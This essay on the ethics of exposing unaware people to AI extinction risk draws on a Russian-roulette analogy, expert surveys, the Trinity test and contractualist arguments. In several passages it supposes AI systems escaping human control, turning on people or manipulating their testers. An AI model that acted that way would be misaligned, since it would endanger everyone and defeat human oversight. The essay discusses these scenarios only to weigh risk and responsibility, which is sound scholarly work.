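| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | IBTimes Australia |
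| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they are answers to different questions. The last is the highest partly because the experts were considering a much smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. They warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies. Hinton says that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of extinction, and Bales and colleagues find little consensus among theorists, some of whom expect extinction by default while others doubt that the risk is significant.

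In the terms used for Roulette, these are all estimates of evidence-relative risk. When Shooter plays, we can check the evidence against a frequency, but we have no long run of civilisations that built advanced AI to check these estimates against. The objective risk, if there is one, could be close to zero or far higher than the surveys suggest.

### Playing more than once

Shooter plays one round and stops, but AI companies release one model after another. Repetition makes even a modest risk serious. If Shooter played four rounds on Target and spun the cylinder each time, the chance of killing her would be 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 per cent.

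The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" in 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Some readers took this for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that he had only said what risk he would tolerate. He then gave a forecast, which happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at 2 per cent, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high or similar. He has since become more worried, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that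 name, he calls on governments to be more cautious.

Häggström treats the Faust parameter as the extinction risk a person would accept from AI development, and warns against applying it separately to each new model. Aaronson was imagining a risk taken once for a single enormous benefit. If 2 per cent is acceptable for one release, it seems acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's model too. With 35 independent releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

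But these calculations assume that the exposures are independent, which is true of a revolver only if Shooter spins the cylinder again before each trigger pull. If she pulled the trigger four times without spinning again, she would try four of the six chambers, and the chance of killing Target would be 67 per cent.

The risks from different AI models are also connected, because developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. In one extreme case, there is a 2 per cent chance that the methods are fatally flawed, so that the first release would kill everyone, and a 98 per cent chance that every release is safe. Given what people know beforehand, each release has a 2 per cent chance of being deadly, and the total risk from all 35 is also 2 per cent. At the other extreme, the dangers would never overlap, and the total would be 35 times 2 per cent, or 70 per cent. So even if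 everyone agreed on the risk of each release, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 70 per cent, depending on how the risks are connected.

Something in between seems more likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all the releases are harmless and a 50 per cent chance that each carries a separate 4 per cent risk of catastrophe. The first release then carries a 2 per cent risk, and the total for 35 is about 38 per cent. After ten safe releases, people could lower their estimate of the chance that the releases are dangerous from 50 to about 40 per cent. Surviving a round of Roulette gives Target's friends no such evidence about another round, because they already know what is in the revolver.

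Real models also change from one release to the next. The risk may fall as developers learn to make them safer, or rise as the models become able to do things that earlier ones couldn't. The expert surveys don't show which will happen, because their questions cover all future advances together. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to multiply their median of 10 per cent by the number of models still to come.

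Repeating a risk also differs from spreading it over many people, as in McCarthy's river example, where somebody probably comes to harm but most people don't. With AI extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does. Häggström calculates that if a release had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. But there would be a 99.9999 per cent chance that it killed nobody. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but hesitates to rely on it alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses.

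### Public warnings and the people they miss

Shooter tells nobody about the round, whereas AI developers have described the danger in public for years, and their warnings grew louder in September 2026. One of Anthropic's safety researchers put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Two days after another researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

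The companies may still be hiding how worried they are, though not the danger itself. Coxon says executives choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private, and Russell says some chief executives have told him privately that they want to disarm.

People can be ignorant of something that nobody is hiding. If Shooter had pinned a notice about the game to the kitchen door after Target went to bed, Shooter wouldn't be keeping the game secret, but Target would know no more than she does in Roulette. Many people are similarly ignorant about AI, but for different reasons.

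Some people have never heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a survey of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing at all. The median gives small countries as much weight as large ones, so 14 per cent is not the share of the world's adults who had heard nothing. In India, 14 per cent had heard a lot and 32 per cent a little, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. The other 54 per cent had heard nothing or didn't answer, which is more than half a billion people in a country with roughly a billion adults. Awareness has probably grown since then, but people who still haven't heard of AI are in the position most like Target's, since they know about neither the gun nor the game.

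Other people know about AI but don't know that anyone thinks it could be catastrophic. They may use a chatbot for homework or recipes, much as Target might know that her housemate collects revolvers. This group is hard to measure because pollsters usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, which introduces the idea to anyone who hadn't heard of it, and don't ask whether people had heard of it before the interview. Many of the people who told Pew that they had heard only a little about AI probably belong to this group, but Pew's question about general awareness can't show how many.

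Some people have heard the warnings and don't believe them. The best figures come from the United States. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults polled by YouGov thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll taken after the warnings of September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Disbelievers are probably at most about a third to a half of American adults, and fewer if some respondents were unsure. The share may differ elsewhere, because Americans hear more about AI than most people do. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about it, compared with 12 per cent of Kenyans.

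Disbelievers are more like someone who hears Shooter describe the game and concludes that the gun is a toy than like the sleeping Target. They may have thought carefully about the question, and they may be right. About half of the AI researchers in the latest survey also put the risk below 10 per cent.

Finally, some people could not understand the warning however clear it was. They include infants, people with very severe intellectual disabilities and people in the last stages of dementia. Pew surveyed only adults, so its figures leave out all children. With about 130 million births a year, nearly 400 million children are under three. They are in the same position as the newborn in the cot, and a better public information campaign would not change that.

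### The Trinity test

Aaronson was asked what right companies have to release language models on "an unsuspecting world". He replied in *Should GPT exist?* that one could ask the same about the printing press, electric power and cars. But the people who introduced those inventions had no particular reason to fear that the inventions would kill everyone. Häggström draws a closer precedent from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

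Before Trinity, the first test explosion, some of the project's physicists worried that the heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this probably would not happen, but because so much was at stake, three of them studied it more closely. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Häggström cites a version of the report dated 1946, so the call for further work may have come too late to influence the decision to test.

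In several ways, Trinity resembles Roulette more closely than AI development does. The project was a wartime secret, so almost everyone alive was exposed to the feared danger without knowing it. The physicists had a serious purpose and would have died with everyone else, but they asked almost no one outside the project. When the feared disaster didn't happen, people carried on as before.

But Häggström writes that we now know the explosion couldn't have ignited the atmosphere. Shooter's revolver held a real bullet, whereas the bomb was more like Beth's gun with the blank in it, because the danger existed only in the physicists' incomplete knowledge. Some of the dangers feared from AI may turn out to be like that. If it proves impossible to build systems that could overpower humanity, or if such systems would never try, future readers may think of today's estimates as we think of the burning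 atmosphere. Or they may learn that the danger was real and that people were lucky. Nobody can yet say which, and Trinity's safe outcome is not evidence about AI.

The physicists also had an advantage over AI developers, because they could use known physics to calculate how quickly the burning air would lose heat, and a single safe explosion showed that bombs of that size would not ignite the atmosphere. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to "autonomously replicate and gather resources", but that more research was needed. This caution reminds Häggström of the physicists' report. The release went safely, but this showed little about the more capable models that would follow.

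## What each view implies for people unaware of AI risk

Rekha grows rice in eastern India. In 2026 she is forty and has never heard of artificial intelligence. Suppose that the companies developing it expose everyone alive to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The danger passes without Rekha ever learning of it, and she dies in her sleep at eighty.

Philosophers developed the three views of Roulette with revolvers, toasters and toxic chemicals in mind. The verdicts on Rekha are inferences from those views, and people who hold the views might not accept them. Häggström and a few others have written about AI itself, and their arguments are attributed to them by name.

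### What Rekha might have lost

If anyone had asked Rekha, she would have said she preferred not to be in danger. But she mainly wants to stay alive and see her children grow up, and she gets both. Bowen's objection about the skier and the snow therefore applies to her as it does to Target.

Placani's appeal to dignity is weaker in the AI case than in Roulette. She limits it to people who increase a danger in order to do harm, and AI companies would rather there were no danger. One could widen the account to cover anyone who gambles with other people's lives. Even then, the developers have no attitude toward Rekha in particular, because they don't know she exists.

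Oberdiek's idea that risk takes away a safe option fits Rekha better than it fits Target, because Target could have slept at a friend's house, while nowhere on Earth is safe from extinction. Still, Rekha could do everything she would otherwise have done, and she didn't die from any of it.

On Stefánsson's account, Rekha lost her safety only if the objective risk was real. Suppose the methods that developers use in 2026 either contain a fatal flaw or don't, and a good enough researcher could tell which. If they contain no flaw, a perfectly informed reasoner would have put this part of the risk at zero, as with Target once the cylinder had stopped. But some of the danger depends on decisions people haven't made yet, such as how fast companies go and whether governments step in. If nobody can predict those decisions, this part of the risk resembles a cylinder that is still turning. In that case,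 although nobody pointed a gun at Rekha, she may have a stronger claim than Target to have lost her safety.

The size of the loss is also a problem for the harm view. Under the formula Bowen uses to test the idea of risk-harm, a 10 per cent chance of losing forty years of life is as bad as losing four years. If eight billion people face that risk from AI, and each has about forty years left, they lose 32 billion years of life in total. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people, which at forty years each is 2.8 billion years. So a period in which AI killed nobody would count as more than ten times worse than the war. A defender of the harm view would do better to say that risk-harm is much smaller than the formula implies.

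If the harm of being put at risk is small, ordinary benefits can easily outweigh it. Suppose AI gives Rekha better monsoon forecasts and her daughter a new vaccine. On the comparative account, Rekha is better off all things considered, so nobody harmed her overall, even if she lost something in one respect. Her neighbour dies of a snakebite in 2027, before any of these benefits reach the village. He was at risk from AI for a much shorter time than Rekha, but he suffered an overall harm because he received no benefit to offset it.

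Someone who uses Feinberg's account might refuse to offset the loss, because a vaccine doesn't give people back the safety they lacked. But that would mean a doctor harms every patient she gives a slightly risky medicine, including the ones it cures.

### Whether anyone wronged her

Low-risk roulette gives good reason to doubt that a right against risk depends only on probability. If it did, the developers would clearly have infringed Rekha's right, because a 10 per cent risk is far above any plausible threshold.

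On Bowen's account, the developers violated Rekha's right only if the catastrophe happens in some nearby possible world. A dangerous system may have come within one careless decision of escaping control. Or disaster may have required a series of unlikely failures, as it would with the toaster, or even have been impossible, as it was at Trinity. Rekha's complaint would depend on which of these was true, and people might never find out, even decades later.

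Smith would ask whether the catastrophe would have needed explaining. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automated process, not from instructions engineers write line by line, and that nobody can say with any certainty how the model will act in situations unlike its training. If that is right, a very capable system that turned on people might need no more explanation than a bullet that happened to be under the hammer. Someone who trusts the training methods would expect an explanation of what went wrong, as with the gas leak. So Smith's account can support either verdict, depending on who is right about the technology.

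Suppose that the expected benefits of AI justify the risk. McCarthy, who thinks the right covers every risk, can say that the developers permissibly infringed Rekha's right and may owe her compensation. A contractualist would say that nobody wronged her if no one could reasonably reject a principle that permits the risk.

That principle may have to include compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as part of what makes risky activities permissible. A company that tests delivery robots can promise to pay anyone the robots injure. No company can make that promise about extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

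### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Contractualists also disagree about when to assess a person's complaint. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for looking at her prospects before anyone acts, which philosophers call the ex ante approach. The ex post approach looks instead at the outcomes that people can foresee. (It doesn't mean waiting to see what happens. If complaints depended on what actually happened, Rekha would have none, for Hurd's reason: no harm, no foul.)

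In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of no protection. With Vaccine 2, we should expect about a thousand deaths, and at least one child will almost certainly die. That child's complaint would be much stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex post approach favours Vaccine 1.

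Frick favours Vaccine 2. If we were choosing for a single child, Ann, and cared only about her, we would choose it too. Rüger puts the value of a healthy life at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which makes Vaccine 1 worth 8 to Ann and Vaccine 2 worth 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each child that we did what was best for her.

This matters for Rekha because nobody in the example asks the children. If Frick is right, a person can be exposed to a deadly risk without her knowledge and have no complaint, as long as the gamble was in her interest. Whether AI development is in her interest depends on how much she stands to gain. On Rüger's scale, with invented values for three people, the gamble is worth taking up to the following risks of death:

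| Person | Life without advanced AI | Life if AI goes well | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with an illness that AI would cure | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Someone whose life AI would improve a good deal | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Rekha, whom AI would help a little | 8 | 8.2 | 2.4% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, developers could tell the first two, but not Rekha, that they had acted in their interest. The figures are also based on the assumption that the only alternative is no advanced AI. If people could have most of the benefits later and more safely, the acceptable risks would be lower.

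When people's interests conflict, Frick's approach favours whoever has the strongest individual complaint. A dying man might have a 30 per cent chance of a cure if AI development goes quickly and none if it slows down. His complaint against delay is stronger than Rekha's complaint against a 10 per cent risk of death. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so the billions of people in Rekha's position wouldn't outweigh him. His complaint would therefore justify fast development, even though it endangers everybody. If his chance of a cure were only 5 per cent, Rekha's complaint would be stronger and the approach would favour slowing down.

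Rüger's own objection is that the ex ante approach gives too much weight to ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. He will either fire at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or fire at the other twenty-five, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but disfigure the hostages. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, then as far as you know, each hostage has a one in twenty-six chance of being in the ordinary one. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. Each hostage's prospects are then slightly better if the villain kills someone (9.62 against 9.52). Frick's approach therefore implies that you should let him kill, though the only thing that has changed is what you can see.

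AI developers never know in advance which people a release will harm. Suppose a release were certain to help terrorists cause an epidemic that killed a million people, but nobody knew which million. Each person alive would face a risk of one in 8,000, so on the ex ante approach a modest benefit to everyone might justify the release. An ex post contractualist would instead ask how we could justify it to the million who die.

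The two approaches differ less about extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that everyone dies. The ex post approach needs a way to discount complaints that will probably never arise, since otherwise even a one in a billion chance of extinction would rule out almost anything. If it discounts them by their probability, it comes close to Frick's approach. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a general dilemma in which ex post objections make most public policies hard to justify, while a purely ex ante view may be hard to tell apart from adding up burdens and benefits. Rüger still prefers an amended ex post approach.

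### What the developers believed

On the fault view, it doesn't matter how close the catastrophe was. What matters is what the developers thought they were doing and why.

The leaders of the main companies can't plead ignorance. Häggström notes that in 2023 Sam Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. A junior engineer who had never thought about the question would be in a different position, as would someone who had studied it and honestly concluded that the danger was negligible.

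Häggström suggests four reasons why the leaders carry on. They may think somebody else will build the technology anyway, that humanity is better off if their own company builds it first, or that they can solve the safety problems in time. They also face commercial pressure. He stresses that these reasons do not automatically excuse the leaders.

Under Alexander and Ferzan's rule, these reasons can make one person culpable and another not, even if they do the same work and put Rekha in the same danger. Suppose one executive believes that her company lowers the total risk from 12 per cent to 10 per cent. By her own estimate she is making Rekha safer, so she isn't culpable, even if she is wrong. Another executive, who believes that his company adds two percentage points to the risk and carries on for the share price, is about as culpable as Shooter.

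The first executive's belief is suspiciously convenient, though. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. At most one of these companies can be the safest winner of the race. Walen would blame people who carelessly underestimate a danger, and a belief that justifies one's own career deserves more checking than most.

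Taking precautions counts in a developer's favour if she has reason to think they work. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, manipulate people, or act on its own. Häggström objects that staff have to use a model to test it, so they are exposed to a model that is dangerously good at manipulation before anyone has established that it is safe to use. If a developer knows that her tests can't detect the main danger, and releases the model because it passed them, the tests don't count in her favour, just as checking that the revolver is clean wouldn't count in Shooter's.

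None of this gives Rekha a complaint of her own. In the case of the closed bedroom door, Shooter disregarded all three housemates equally. A reckless developer likewise disregards eight billion people, and he would be just as culpable if Rekha had never been born.

### The driver who asks first

In Häggström's taxi example, the driver asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge, and they decline. Häggström writes that Altman, by contrast, has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. If the driver jumped the bridge while his passengers slept, and landed safely, the case would be like Roulette, except that the passengers would have had better odds.

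Requiring everyone's informed consent to AI risk would let any one person stop the project for all. Doctors require consent before an operation, but a patient who refuses surgery doesn't stop anyone else from having it, whereas nobody can release a system that might kill everyone only to the people who have agreed to the risk. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people. In Hansson's view, anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can't opt out.

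A veto is also one-sided, because it would let Rekha stop the companies but wouldn't let the dying man override her. Among eight billion people, somebody would object to almost anything, including measures that make everyone safer.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he wrote that we had "none of this". Even if all goes well and humanity survives, he expects the companies' plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do this without people's collective agreement.

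This would do more for an American than for Rekha. Most of the leading companies are American, and she can't vote in the United States. Häggström wants regulation there first and binding international agreements soon afterwards, but those agreements might not give her much say either. Scher and colleagues quote a statement from late 2025 that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is, among other things, "strong public buy-in". The treaty they propose would have an executive council that starts with the United States and China, and other countries would mostly join later, so Rekha's government might have little influence over when the ban ended. She would probably mind that less than the original gamble, since the treaty is meant to take her out of danger.

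### The case for ordinary politics

Opponents can reply that Häggström is asking for something no other technology has needed. Governments approve dams, airports and chemical plants that could kill people who never agreed to them, and a citizen who voted against a dam may still have to live below it. Nobody thinks each project needs its own election, because people choose representatives to weigh such risks for them.

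Elected politicians have also considered the dangers of AI. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill addressing AI's possible existential risk. On this view, letting the companies continue is a political decision like any other, and voters who dislike it can elect someone else.

The expected benefits of AI strengthen the argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of consensus that AI poses an existential risk at all. Regulation would delay the benefits, and some people would die waiting for them. If a legitimate government has weighed all this and decided to go ahead, it may seem that nobody has wronged the people who were never asked.

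This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a risk is permissible only if each person has accepted it. It is less convincing in Rekha's case, because Californians elected the governor who vetoed the bill and she had no part in that choice. Democratic control also works partly by correcting mistakes. If a dam bursts, the survivors can sue its owners and vote out the minister who approved it, but after human extinction nobody would be left to do either.

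A lack of consensus is not evidence that the risk is small. Druzin and colleagues point out that even Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precautionary regulation McGinnis relies on, thinks a large margin of safety makes sense for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Expected benefits can still justify some risk, but anyone who makes that argument has to give a figure for the risk or at least a limit, and politicians who merely fail to pass a law have done neither.

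### Whether telling people is enough

Suppose the companies made sure everyone knew about the risk. A health worker visits Rekha's village, explains what AI is and says that some of the people building it think it could kill everyone.

Telling people about the risk would end one kind of wrong, if keeping them in the dark is a wrong in itself. But telling them is different from asking whether they accept the risk. If the taxi driver announced that he was about to jump the bridge and then did so, his passengers would still have a complaint. His announcement would make a real difference only if they could get out or make him stop.

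Rekha can't get out, and no one could infer from her silence that she agreed. David Hume argued similarly against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Telling Rekha about the risk would let her consent to it, but wouldn't mean that she had. The information is valuable mostly because she could then object, join a campaign or vote for someone who took the risk seriously. It might also frighten her, and if she could do nothing about the danger, the fear would be the first loss she could feel. That is a reason to give people some influence when telling them about the risk, rather than a reason to keep quiet. Telling her would not help her newborn grandson, who needs someone to object on his behalf.

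On the fault view, a public warning can even count against the person who gives it. If an executive tells the public that his product might end the world, and carries on for profit, his warning proves that he knew about the risk.

### The right to life when nobody dies

Russell accused governments, the landlords in the comparison with Roulette, of dereliction. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring governments to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A government may be violating the right even if such threats "do not result in loss of life".

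This looks like official support for the view that one can wrong people without harming them. The support is limited, because the case the Committee cites, *Chongwe v. Zambia*, concerned a politician whom the police had shot and wounded. He survived, but he had been harmed and knew it. The Committee doesn't say whether a government can violate the right of someone who never noticed the danger, although its wording doesn't rule that out.

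Druzin and colleagues apply the comment to the risk of extinction from AI. They argue that governments have a duty to regulate AI development even though scientists disagree about the danger, because the right to life now includes a precautionary principle. Part of their evidence is a case in which the Committee considered threats to life that rising sea levels could pose in ten to fifteen years. A government must also take measures to ensure that companies on its territory don't foreseeably endanger the lives of people in other countries, so the United States could have a duty to Rekha.

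The paper acknowledges that the duty binds only governments. International human rights law does not yet impose legal obligations on AI companies, so the landlord, who stands for the government, may be liable while Shooter, who stands for the company, is not.

The argument is easiest to challenge where it relies on environmental cases. The Human Rights Committee endorses precaution in a paragraph about pollution and climate change, and limits the general duty to reasonable measures that don't impose disproportionate burdens. A government could reply that extinction from AI is too speculative to be reasonably foreseeable, but this is harder to defend when the people building the systems have predicted the danger themselves.

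The same environmental paragraph requires governments to give people appropriate access to information about hazards. In *Tătar v. Romania*, which Druzin and colleagues also discuss, the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and failing to inform the public. If courts extended that reasoning to AI, a government could breach two duties to Rekha, first by letting the companies endanger her and second by never telling her about the danger.
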